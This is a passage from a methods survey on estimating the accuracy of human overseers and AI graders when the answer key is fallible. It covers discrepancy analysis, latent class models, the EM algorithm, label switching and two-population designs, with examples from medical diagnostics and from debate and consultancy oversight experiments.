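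Shared errors can also hide the key's faults entirely. If the overseer is wrong on every question the expert gets wrong, the two agree on 900 answers, and a perfect resolver upholds the expert on all the rest. Researchers would conclude that the key had no errors when it had 100, and would report 90% accuracy for an overseer who is right 80% of the time.

Test developers still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that the test's agreement with positive reference results improved to 95.3% after researchers investigated 62 discrepant results, although 34 of these remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* uses a safer approach. It describes what researchers found when they investigated the discrepancies but does not recalculate the test's performance.

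AI researchers face a similar temptation, because capable models are good at spotting wrong labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to flag suspicious labels in existing datasets and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. When a model was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was right over two-thirds of the time. Correcting such labels can improve a dataset considerably, but checking only the labels that models flag will tend to miss the errors that the models share with the key.

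### The JEV re-adjudication

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, re-examined disputed labels while comparing two language models as graders. JEV is an inexpensive model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model that costs 277 times as much per judgment. From 990 items in three benchmarks, Li and colleagues selected all 163 on which at least one grader disagreed with the benchmark's label, and added 20 controls on which both graders agreed with the label.

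A member of Li and colleagues' team judged all 183 items without seeing the labels or the graders' verdicts. The plan called for a second person, but the team used another language model instead. The model disagreed with the team member on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors decided those.

Scores changed most on HaluEval, where graders decide whether the evidence supplied with a question supports an answer. Both graders had disagreed with the original label on 26 of the 240 answers, and on 24 of these the re-examined label matched their verdict. Of those 24, 23 were supported answers originally labeled as hallucinations. With the new labels, JEV's score rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%.

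Discrepancy analysis would raise both scores in any case, so the controls help show how far to trust the new figures. If the benchmark were also often wrong where both graders agreed with it, some of those errors should have shown up among the 20 controls. None did. The new judgment matched the label on 18 and was inconclusive on the other two.

However, only six of the controls came from HaluEval, and they had to represent 204 answers that nobody had disputed. If 10% of the labels on those answers were wrong, GPT-6's true score would be about 90%, but six randomly chosen controls would still all have correct labels about half the time. Li and colleagues call the corrected scores a sensitivity analysis and say that the study was not a random audit.

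The comparison between the two graders is more reliable than either score. When both give the same verdict on an answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the labels on answers where they differ can affect the gap between their scores. Li and colleagues re-examined all of those answers, of which HaluEval had only ten. JEV was right on six of the ten according to the benchmark's labels, but GPT-6 was right on eight according to the new judgments, which turned JEV's lead of 0.8 points into a deficit of 2.5 (95% interval 0.4 to 5.0).

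Oversight researchers could compare protocols in the same way. If overseers judge the same AI answers after a debate and after a consultancy, a better panel needs to re-examine only the answers on which the two verdicts differ, without knowing which protocol produced which verdict. This would show how much the protocols differ in accuracy, but not how accurate either one is.

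## Latent class models: estimating accuracy without a trusted key

The Staquet formula requires the expert's error rates to be known, and the accuracy of a composite key depends on the accuracy of its sources. A latent class model needs neither known error rates nor a trusted key, because it estimates every rater's error rates, including the expert's, from how often the raters agree. AI researchers now fit such models to panels of language models, but no published study appears to have fitted one to the verdicts of human overseers. The oversight examples below therefore use assumed error rates.

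### The likelihood

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed the model for any number of raters, each with their own error rates. In one of their datasets, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery, according to a review by Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, applied the same idea to the usual problem in medicine, comparing a new test with a fallible standard one. They used two groups of patients with different disease rates.

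To see how the model works, add a language-model judge to the running example. This is another model that accepts or rejects the same 1,000 AI answers, and it is right 85% of the time. Let M = 1 when it accepts an answer. Nobody knows whether a given answer is correct, so the probability of any pattern of verdicts has to cover both possibilities:

P(V = v, K = k, M = m) = π × P(v | T = 1) × P(k | T = 1) × P(m | T = 1) + (1 − π) × P(v | T = 0) × P(k | T = 0) × P(m | T = 0)

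Multiplying the probabilities on each side of the plus sign again assumes conditional independence. For example, the probability that the overseer and the expert accept an answer and the judge rejects it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.0625, or about 62 questions in 1,000.

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all the questions. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error rates that make this product as large as possible. In the running example, the fit has only these patterns to work from:

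| Verdicts | Questions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 615 |
| Only the overseer differs | 165 |
| Only the judge differs | 125 |
| Only the expert differs | 95 |

### Why three raters are enough

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation of each rater's accuracy from these counts. It codes an accepted answer as +1 and a rejected one as −1, and codes the truth the same way. A rater's verdict times the truth is then +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong, so for a rater with accuracy a it averages 2a − 1.

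Now multiply the overseer's verdict v by the expert's verdict k. The truth t is either +1 or −1, so t² is always 1 and v × k equals (v × t) × (k × t). If the two err independently and each is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

average of v × k = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Here b is the expert's accuracy. Researchers can calculate the left side without knowing the correct answers, because it is the share of questions on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. The overseer and the expert agree on 740 questions and disagree on 260, which gives 0.48. The overseer and the judge agree on 710, which gives 0.42, and the expert and the judge agree on 780, which gives 0.56.

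On its own, the 0.48 fits many pairs of accuracies, but the third rater settles the matter. Multiplying the overseer's two averages and dividing by the third cancels everything except the overseer's own term:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36

The square root is 0.6, so the overseer is right 80% of the time. The same steps recover the expert's 90% and the judge's 85%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the overseer's accuracy is about 3 points. This is slightly smaller than the Staquet formula's 3.4 points, even though that formula was given the expert's accuracy. The difference comes from the additional information in the judge's verdicts.

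Most raters are not equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, but *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that three raters are still enough. It uses covariances, which measure how much more often raters accept the same answer than they would by coincidence. With verdicts coded 1 and 0, the covariance of two raters is π(1 − π) times the product of their Youden's J values, where π is the prevalence. The corresponding quantity for all three raters is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) times the product of their J values. The extra factor makes it possible to solve for π, and each rater's sensitivity and specificity can then be calculated from its J and overall acceptance rate.

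In a real example from Walter and Irwig, three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the other 145. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the thickening and that the readers' sensitivities were 76%, 64% and 75%. Using the readers' majority vote as the answer key would have given higher sensitivities of 86%, 75% and 84%, partly because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority.

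However, the standard errors of the model's sensitivities were 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. Oversight researchers would have the same trouble estimating specificity when the AI is rarely wrong. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that three-way agreement is also hard to estimate from limited data. The simpler of their two alternatives uses only pairs of raters, but for each category it needs a rater who almost never applies that label by mistake, and an oversight study with such raters would have little need for a latent class model.

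### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

With more raters, or when some raters skip some questions, researchers usually fit the model by computer. Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the truth and estimating the error rates:

1. Give each answer a provisional probability q of being correct. A simple choice is q = 1 if most raters accept it and q = 0 if most reject it.
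2. Estimate the error rates as if these probabilities were labels. A rater's sensitivity is the sum of q over the answers the rater accepted, divided by the sum of q over all answers. Specificity is the sum of 1 − q over the answers the rater rejected, divided by the sum of 1 − q over all answers. The prevalence is the average of q.
3. Use these estimates to calculate a new q for each answer by Bayes' rule. This is the T = 1 half of the likelihood formula divided by the sum of both halves.
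4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the running example, the estimates move like this:

| | Overseer | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 83.5% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| After one update of q | 80.9% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| After two updates | 80.3% | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| Final estimates | 80% | 90% | 85% |

The initial majority vote overestimates the accuracy of all three raters. The algorithm corrects this by giving the majority answer less weight when the raters who agree on it are less accurate. The majority is right 93% of the time when only the overseer disagrees, but 72% when only the expert does. If the expert were 97% accurate, the model would choose the expert's answer over the one the other two gave, which a majority vote can never do.

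The algorithm does not always find the best-fitting estimates, although Dawid and Skene call it "a slow but sure way" to them. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm can stop at estimates that fit better than any nearby but are not the best overall. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) therefore calculates the starting values from the raters' patterns of agreement, and finds that this works better than starting at random. Another remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the best-fitting result.

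### Label switching

The number 0.36 has two square roots, 0.6 and −0.6. Under the negative root, the overseer is right only 20% of the time, the expert 10% and the judge 15%. These three would produce exactly the same counts as the original three, because reversing everyone's accuracy doesn't change how often they agree.

Every latent class model of this kind is subject to label switching. Hui and Walter show that any solution has a second version with the two classes swapped. The prevalence π becomes 1 − π, each sensitivity becomes 1 minus the old specificity, and each specificity becomes 1 minus the old sensitivity. Adding more questions can't show which solution is correct, because both fit any dataset equally well.

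Researchers therefore have to assume something about how accurate the raters are. Hui and Walter require the standard test to have a positive J, and Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the raters do better than chance. The manual for Stan recommends prior probabilities that favour better-than-chance raters. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the verdicts of several language-model judges, includes a version of the algorithm that starts every judge's sensitivity and specificity at a random value between 50% and 100%.

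The assumption that raters are right more often than not is usually safe for doctors, but a set of questions about popular misconceptions could break it. Suppose three raters fall for these misconceptions so often that each is right only 40% of the time, with independent errors. Their verdicts would look just like those of three raters who are right 60% of the time, and the model would estimate their accuracy as 60%.

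### What the latent class stands for

The model divides the answers into the two classes that best explain the raters' agreement. Researchers then interpret that division as the truth, although nothing in the likelihood requires T to mean "correct".

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and all three raters judge them by how authoritative they sound. 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones sound authoritative. Each rater independently recognises 90% of the authoritative answers and 90% of the unauthoritative ones. The model will estimate that each rater is 90% accurate, but each is right about correctness only 74% of the time (90% of 80%, plus 10% of 20%). The model fits the data perfectly, so checking its fit cannot reveal the mistake.

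The estimates get worse if only the expert judges correctness, recognising it 90% of the time, while the overseer and the judge still go by how authoritative the answer sounds. The overseer and the judge then agree with each other more often than either agrees with the expert. The model therefore estimates their accuracy at 90% each and the expert's at 74%, even though the expert is the most accurate of the three.

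Walter and Irwig recognised this possibility in the X-ray study. The second reader appeared to be the least accurate, but they note that the results are also consistent with the first and third readers making the same mistakes.

In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (2005), Pepe and Janes worked out how the estimates depend on agreement between pairs and triples of tests. They concluded that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails, and cautioned against using the method in practice. In the later journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they instead asked researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how each test works.

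### When the model overstates accuracy

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives conditions under which a latent class model cannot underestimate accuracy. The basic result, from a 1988 paper by Uebersax, requires that each rater identify the model's classes at least as well as chance, and that the verdicts be independent of the truth within each class. If both conditions hold, the model's estimates of sensitivity and specificity are at least as high as the true values.

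The true rate at which raters accept wrong answers can't be lower than the model's estimate, because it is an average of the rates in two groups. Some wrong answers are in the model's "wrong" class, where raters accept them at the estimated rate. The rest are in its "correct" class, where raters accept answers at least as often. The same argument applies to the rate at which raters reject correct answers.

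In the example where all three raters judge an answer by how authoritative it sounds, both conditions hold, and the model overestimates everyone's accuracy. If only the expert judges correctness, the second condition fails for the expert, because whether an answer is correct affects the expert's verdict even among equally authoritative answers. The model then underestimates the expert's accuracy but still overestimates the overseer's.

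Spencer compares the model with better evidence in a study of 666 people who took three hearing tests, for which Pepe and Janes had also obtained results from a gold standard:

| | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: gold standard | Specificity: model | Specificity: gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| Test 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| Test 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

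These are large errors. The first test's J is 0.71 according to the model and 0.26 according to the gold standard.

Another of Spencer's examples is closer to an expert with a fixed misconception. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades and checked the answers against university records. Among graduates whose records showed a D or an F, 26% failed to report it when asked about such grades directly, and 25% when asked for their worst grade. The latent class model estimated these shares at 2% and 1%. People who forget or conceal a grade on one question probably do so on the other too, so the model would treat their consistent denials as evidence that they had never received a bad grade.

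Spencer also extends the result to models that include features of each case, such as the strength of the evidence in a criminal trial. These models can overstate errors as well as understate them, but under further assumptions the fitted model gives an upper limit on the overstatement. In a sample of 271 US trials, the model estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who belonged in the "not guilty" class and that judges would have convicted 37%. Spencer's limits imply that the true rates were at least about 25% for juries and 19% for judges, ignoring sampling error. The sample was not random, and Spencer warns against generalising from it.

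The correct verdict in a trial can also be hard to define. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution can't prove it, "guilty" is factually correct but "not guilty" is legally correct. Similarly, an AI's answer can be true without being supported by the passage the overseer was asked to use. If the expert judges truth and the overseer judges support, the latent class may not match either one.

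### The campylobacter study

Infectious disease is a more favourable setting, because a patient either has the microbe or doesn't. Hui and Walter estimated that two skin tests for tuberculosis missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The check is encouraging, but those patients came from the sanatorium study that supplied much of the data for the estimates, and it doesn't measure specificity.

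*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) applied latent class models to tests for campylobacter, a common bacterial cause of gastroenteritis. Laboratories usually diagnose it by culture, which means growing the bacteria from a stool sample, but the bacteria are fragile and some die before they can grow. The study compared culture with four newer tests in 623 patients at two French hospitals. One of the four detects the bacterium's DNA, and the other three detect its antigens, molecules that antibodies recognise.

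The three antigen tests can make the same mistakes, and the model that assumed independence fitted poorly. It predicted that 34 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did. A model that allowed the antigen tests to share errors predicted 40. It narrowly passed the overall checks of fit, but left some of the agreement within two pairs of tests unexplained.

According to this model, 10.5% of the patients were infected, compared with 9.0% according to culture. The two prevalence estimates are close, but culture's estimated sensitivity was only 82% (95% interval 70% to 90%). Scoring the other tests against culture therefore understated their positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right, by 12% to 18%. In the model, the two best antigen tests had sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%.

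Asselineau and colleagues had good reasons to interpret the latent class as infection, because they knew what each test detects and could predict from this which tests would share errors. They still acknowledge that clinicians may see the model as a black box. Oversight researchers know much less about why an expert and a language model make the same mistake.

As a further check, Asselineau and colleagues left out each antigen test in turn and found that the other estimates changed little. An oversight study with only three raters couldn't do this, because two raters are too few to fit the model. It couldn't test the assumption of independence either, because three raters provide only just enough information to estimate the error rates. Walter and Irwig note that a fourth rater makes such a test possible, though the test may often miss a violation.

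## When each question has only one or two expert labels

Most oversight experiments record only two labels for each AI answer, one from the overseer and one from the answer key. A latent class model needs three, so researchers must substitute an assumption for the missing label. The choice of assumption can change the overseer's estimated accuracy by 20 points or more.

### Counting what the data can determine

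With R raters, each answer gets one of 2^R patterns of accepts and rejects. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so a set of questions supplies 2^R − 1 independent frequencies, and S separate sets supply S(2^R − 1). If the raters' error rates are the same in every set, there are 2R + S unknowns: two error rates per rater and one prevalence per set.

| Design | Frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
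| One overseer and one expert, one set of questions | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one set | 7 | 7 |
| One overseer and one expert, two sets | 6 | 6 |
| One overseer and one expert, three sets | 9 | 7 |

The running example shows what a shortage of two means in practice. The overseer and the expert both accept 370 answers, both reject 370, and disagree on 260, half of them each way. All of the following would produce exactly those counts, even with independent errors:

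| AI's answers that are correct | Overseer's sensitivity / specificity | Expert's sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| 50% | 74% / 74% | 100% / 100% |
| 50% | 100% / 100% | 74% / 74% |
| 40% | 86% / 74% | 100% / 83% |
| 68% | 74% / 100% | 74% / 100% |

More questions would make the counts more precise but would not show which row is correct. If both raters beat chance and err independently, the counts still imply that the AI is right on between 32% and 68% of the questions and that the overseer's sensitivity and specificity are each at least 74%.

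Estimates can be unstable even when there are more frequencies than unknowns. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* (Hemati, Meletis and colleagues, 2022) compared four tests for a bowel infection in 73 sheep and 54 goats. The study had 15 frequencies and 13 unknowns for each species, but many patterns of results never occurred in so few animals. The estimates were unstable until Hemati and colleagues added outside information about the tests' specificities.

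### Two sets of questions with different prevalence

Hui and Walter's solution was to give the same two tests to two groups of patients with different disease rates. The second group adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence, because the model assumes each test has the same error rates in both groups.

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example are split into two sets of 500, and the AI answers 70% of one set correctly and 30% of the other.

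| | Mostly correct set | Mostly wrong set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 255 | 115 |
| Only the overseer accepts | 55 | 75 |
| Only the expert accepts | 75 | 55 |
| Both reject | 115 | 255 |

Added together, the two columns give the counts that fitted every row of the previous table, but separately they have only one solution in which both raters beat chance. Let d be the unknown difference in prevalence between the sets. A rater's acceptance rate differs between them by d times the rater's Youden's J. The overseer accepts 62% of one set and 38% of the other, and the expert accepts 66% and 34%, so

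J_overseer × d = 0.24 and J_expert × d = 0.32

The overseer's J is therefore three-quarters of the expert's. To find their size, we need the covariance of the two raters' verdicts, which equals π(1 − π) × J_overseer × J_expert. It is 0.1008 in both sets, so the two prevalences must lie equally far above and below 50%. This makes π(1 − π) equal to (1 − d²)/4, and rearranging gives

J_overseer × J_expert = 4 × 0.1008 + 0.24 × 0.32 = 0.48

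The only positive values that fit are 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 90%.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies this design to machine-learning classifiers and gives the formulas for the general case. With some data, the number under the square root in these formulas is zero or negative, so there is no solution.

The method also needs a large difference in prevalence between the two sets of questions. With 500 questions in each set, the 95% margin of error on the overseer's accuracy is about 4 points when the prevalences are 70% and 30%, but about 14 points when they are 55% and 45%. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the groups have similar prevalences.

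### Finding two suitable sets in an oversight experiment

Consultancy experiments usually fix the prevalence at 50%, so the method can't be used. Researchers could instead have the consultant argue for the marked answer on 70% of one set and 30% of the other, but the method still wouldn't correct for errors in the key. Once we know an answer's label, knowing which set it came from tells us nothing more about how the overseer will judge it. The method would therefore treat the label itself as the latent class. In the running example, it would conclude that the key has no errors and that the overseer is right 74% of the time, which is the raw score.

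Researchers have to vary the prevalence, here how often the consultant is right, without using the answer key. With four-option multiple-choice questions, they could assign the consultant a random option in one set, which makes it right 25% of the time, and let it choose its own answer in the other. Kenton and colleagues used a similar design, comparing assigned answers with ones the consultant chose, but their overseers' error rates changed between the two conditions.

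Even a small change of this kind can badly distort the estimates. Suppose overseers defer more to an AI that is usually right. Their sensitivity is 85% and their specificity 75% on the mostly correct set, and these figures are swapped on the mostly wrong set. Their accuracy is 82% on both sets, and the expert's is still 90%. The Hui-Walter method would estimate 87% for the overseers and 85% for the expert, wrongly ranking the overseers higher. The model would still fit the data perfectly, because its six unknowns can reproduce the six frequencies exactly.

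A third set of questions provides two spare frequencies for testing the model, but the test can easily miss the problem. If the AI were right on half of the third set and the overseers were 80% accurate on it, the overseers would agree with the expert on 74% of the questions. The estimates from the first two sets predict 75.6%. With 500 questions, that 1.6-point difference is well within the margin of error on the observed agreement, which is nearly 4 points.

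*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) found a related bias in simulations. When a test's sensitivity differed between two groups, the estimate was closer to the sensitivity in the group with more disease, because that group supplied most of the evidence about sensitivity. For overseers, the estimated sensitivity would be closer to its value in the set where the AI is mostly right.

Medical researchers can sometimes defend their choice of groups with knowledge about the disease. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* divided New Zealand's cattle by island, because the infection spreads mainly through livestock movements, most of which stay within one island. Slote and Lee suggest using a clustering algorithm to divide a single population. The resulting groups may have different prevalences, but clustering gives no reason to expect equal error rates.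 Dividing exam questions by subject has the same weakness, since different experts write the labels for chemistry and law.

### Why two protocols are not two populations

The two groups of questions in an experiment comparing debate with consultancy can't serve as Hui and Walter's two populations, because a protocol is supposed to change the overseer's accuracy, so the overseer needs separate error rates in each group. Walter and Irwig show that if every rater's error rates vary between populations, extra populations never help, because each one brings a full set of new unknowns. Here only the overseer's error rates vary, but a new protocol still adds two unknowns and only two new pieces of information (how often its overseers accept answers, and how often they and the expert accept the same one), so the analysis is still two pieces of information short.

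*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* discusses the same difficulty in a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle. Pooling vaccinated and unvaccinated animals would reduce the number of samples needed from 80,000 to about 40,000, but this is valid only if vaccination does not affect the test's accuracy. Otherwise, the pooled estimates will be too high for one group and too low for the other.

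Walter and Irwig describe a human tuberculosis study that overcame this shortage. Everyone received the Mantoux skin test and, at random, one of two other tests. An oversight study could use a similar design, with an expert labelling every question and overseers judging half after a debate and half after a consultancy. The tuberculosis researchers repeated the Mantoux test on people who had been negative on it but positive on the other test, which supplied the two missing frequencies. The oversight equivalent would be to ask the expert again about answers that the expert rejected and the overseer accepted. But if the expert repeated a misconception, the model would treat the repeated label as independent confirmation.

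### Prior information about the expert

A Bayesian analysis gives estimates even when the unknowns outnumber the frequencies, because it starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before anyone looks at the data. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) fits such a model to two classifiers and one unlabelled dataset, where there are three frequencies and five unknowns.

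The priors have to supply the information that the labels don't. Suppose researchers believe that the expert in the running example is between 85% and 95% accurate, and that each rater is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. The same correction as before then puts the overseer's accuracy between 77% and 84%. Even a million questions would barely narrow this range, because they would only make the estimate of 74% agreement more precise. The range is useful if good evidence supports the prior, and Lewis and Torgerson insist on such evidence because an arbitrary guess can strongly influence the results.

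A prior that looks neutral can also favour high accuracy. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, recommend requiring every test's J to be above zero to prevent label switching. If all combinations of sensitivity and specificity start out equally plausible, this requirement removes the half with a negative J and raises the average sensitivity in the prior from 50% to 67%. Denwood and colleagues also advise checking whether the data can determine the unknowns before fitting the model, because the software may return reasonable-looking results even when the data can't.

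### Equality restrictions

Researchers can also reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that some error rates are equal or zero. Walter and Irwig review several such assumptions, which give very different answers in the running example.

One approach assumes that both raters are equally accurate and that each is as good on correct answers as on wrong ones. Agreement of 74% then implies that each is right about 85% of the time, which overrates the overseer by 5 points and underrates the expert by the same amount. Equal accuracy is also hard to justify in an oversight experiment, since the experimenters chose the overseer for knowing less than the expert.

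Another approach assumes that neither rater ever accepts a wrong answer. Medical researchers have similarly assumed that neither mammography nor physical examination gives false positives, to estimate how many breast cancers both had missed. In the running example, the assumption implies that the AI is right on 68% of questions and that both raters have a sensitivity of 74%. Few oversight researchers could make this assumption, because they run these experiments to find out how often overseers accept wrong answers. The opposite assumption, that neither rater ever rejects a correct answer, might suit programming problems if raters could reject a solution only by showing an input on which it fails.

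A weaker assumption lets the raters differ in accuracy but requires each to be equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. This leaves three unknowns to estimate from three frequencies. On the mostly correct set above, it recovers the right accuracies without using the other set. But at a prevalence of 50%, each rater accepts half of the answers regardless of accuracy, so two of the three frequencies provide no information about accuracy. The assumption can also be false, as it was for the overseers who questioned Michael and colleagues' human consultants.

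### Many experts who each label a few questions

The key for a large set of questions often comes from many experts, each of whom labels a small part. Three experts can be enough to estimate each one's accuracy, even if no question has three labels. If Ann and Ben share some questions, Ben and Carla share others, and Ann and Carla share a third set, each pair's rate of agreement can go into the formula for the three-rater case.

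Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, worked out when this is possible for raters who are each as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. The condition depends on a graph in which each rater is a point and a line joins any two who have judged the same question. The accuracies can be recovered unless some connected part of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its raters divide into two groups with lines only between the groups. The raters must also be right more often than wrong on the whole, to rule out label switching.

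The usual oversight design fails this condition. If one overseer and one expert judge each question, every line joins an overseer to an expert, however many of each there are. We could then raise every expert's J from 0.8 to 1 and lower every overseer's from 0.6 to 0.48 without changing any agreement rate. Giving some questions to two experts fixes this if an overseer has also shared questions with both experts. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) shows that, with 20 raters, it can in principle be enough for 21 of the 190 possible pairs to share questions, if those pairs form the right pattern.

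Researchers should choose at random which questions go to a second expert. If they send only the difficult ones, the experts will disagree more often than usual and appear less accurate than they are.

Pairs have a further limitation when raters are not equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Pairwise data from W raters yield at most 2W independent numbers, which are each rater's acceptance rate and each rater's J multiplied by a common unknown factor that depends on the prevalence. There are 2W + 1 unknowns, one more than the data can determine. The fixed 50% prevalence of consultancy experiments can supply the missing number. If the experimenter assigns one of two options at random and exactly one is right, we know the prevalence without consulting the key.

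When the prevalence is unknown, the stronger of the two pairwise results from Ibrahim and colleagues requires two separate groups of raters, each with specialists in every category. Every rater in one group must also overlap with every rater in the other. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) reduces this to one set of specialists and shows how to reconstruct missing overlaps by assigning a few raters to questions that others have labelled. With only two categories, though, the condition is very strict because at least one rater must never accept a wrong answer and at least one must never reject a correct answer.

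The main advantage of using pairs of experts rather than triples is that pairs need less data. Ibrahim and colleagues show that estimating how often two raters give a particular pair of labels, to within an error ε, requires a number of shared questions proportional to 1/ε². For three raters, the corresponding bound is larger by a factor of at least the number of categories. Three experts also have fewer questions in common. If each expert labels a random fifth of 1,000 questions, two experts share about 40 questions and three share about 8.

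In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, several classifiers sorted records into two categories. When every classifier labelled every record, methods based on pairs and on triples both got about 15.7% of the final labels wrong. When each classifier labelled only a random fifth of the records, the best method based on pairs got 17.6% wrong. The two based on triples got 24% and 25% wrong, worse than a simple majority vote at 20.6%. The test measured how well the methods recovered the labels, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they estimate each rater's accuracy.

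Real overlaps can be much sparser than this. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and colleagues, 2020) examines a dataset in which 177 people supplied labels, but each shared questions with fewer than three others on average. It warns that when overlaps are sparse, even a few people who deliberately answer wrongly might skew the estimates. Extra raters don't necessarily help much. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that the best achievable precision depends on the three most informative raters and on the average reliability of the whole group.

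### Overseers under different protocols as extra raters

An answer gets three verdicts if one overseer judges it after a debate, another judges it after a consultancy, and an expert labels it. This gives seven frequencies and seven unknowns, with no additional experts. But the two overseers may read the same misleading quotation or false claim, especially if one model supplies the arguments in both protocols.

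Suppose the overseer is right 80% of the time after debates and 70% after consultancies, and the expert is right 90% of the time. On 100 of the 1,000 questions, the same false argument misleads both overseers. Otherwise all errors are independent.

| | True accuracy | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer after debate | 80% | 93% |
| Overseer after consultancy | 70% | 79% |
| Expert | 90% | 78% |

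The model attributes the disagreement to expert error, as in the earlier example of raters swayed by an authoritative tone. If every question that misled the overseer after a debate also misled the overseer after a consultancy, the formula would give an impossible accuracy of 105%, which would at least reveal the problem. The estimates in the table look plausible, so they don't reveal it.

The model does correctly estimate one comparison, that the overseer's J is 1.5 times as large after debates as after consultancies. But this ratio depends only on how often each overseer agrees with the expert, so researchers can calculate it directly from the raw scores.

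Three raters don't supply enough information to fit a model that includes shared errors. If two overseers can share errors on both correct and wrong answers, the model has nine unknowns, but the data still provide only seven frequencies. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) tries to avoid this problem by alternating between two steps. The first estimates the tests' accuracy while holding the dependence between tests fixed, and the second uses those estimates to update the dependence. Each step is solvable on its own, but alternating between them adds no information, and the method needs suitable starting values.

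Medical researchers face the same problem when they repeat a test on one patient, as with stool tests for bowel cancer. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that the tests' own error rates limit how strongly their results can depend on each other. In the example above, the overseers can't be wrong together on more than 200 questions, because the overseer makes only 200 errors after debates. But the number of shared errors could still be anywhere from 0 to 200.

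Restricting one part of a model can make it possible to add a term for dependence between tests. Lewis and Torgerson illustrate this with three tests on 200 subjects, assuming that one test never gives a false positive. They estimate a prevalence of 18.3% if all three tests err independently, and 36.2% if the model allows two tests' misses to be correlated.

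## Adding language-model judges as extra raters

Language models could supply the verdicts that most oversight experiments lack. A language-model judge can accept or reject 1,000 answers for much less than a second expert would charge, giving a latent class model a third rater besides the overseer and the first expert. A second judge adds a fourth, and with four raters researchers can start to test whether errors are independent. But language models learn from much the same text, some of which people have also read, so a judge may repeat the overseer's or the expert's mistakes.

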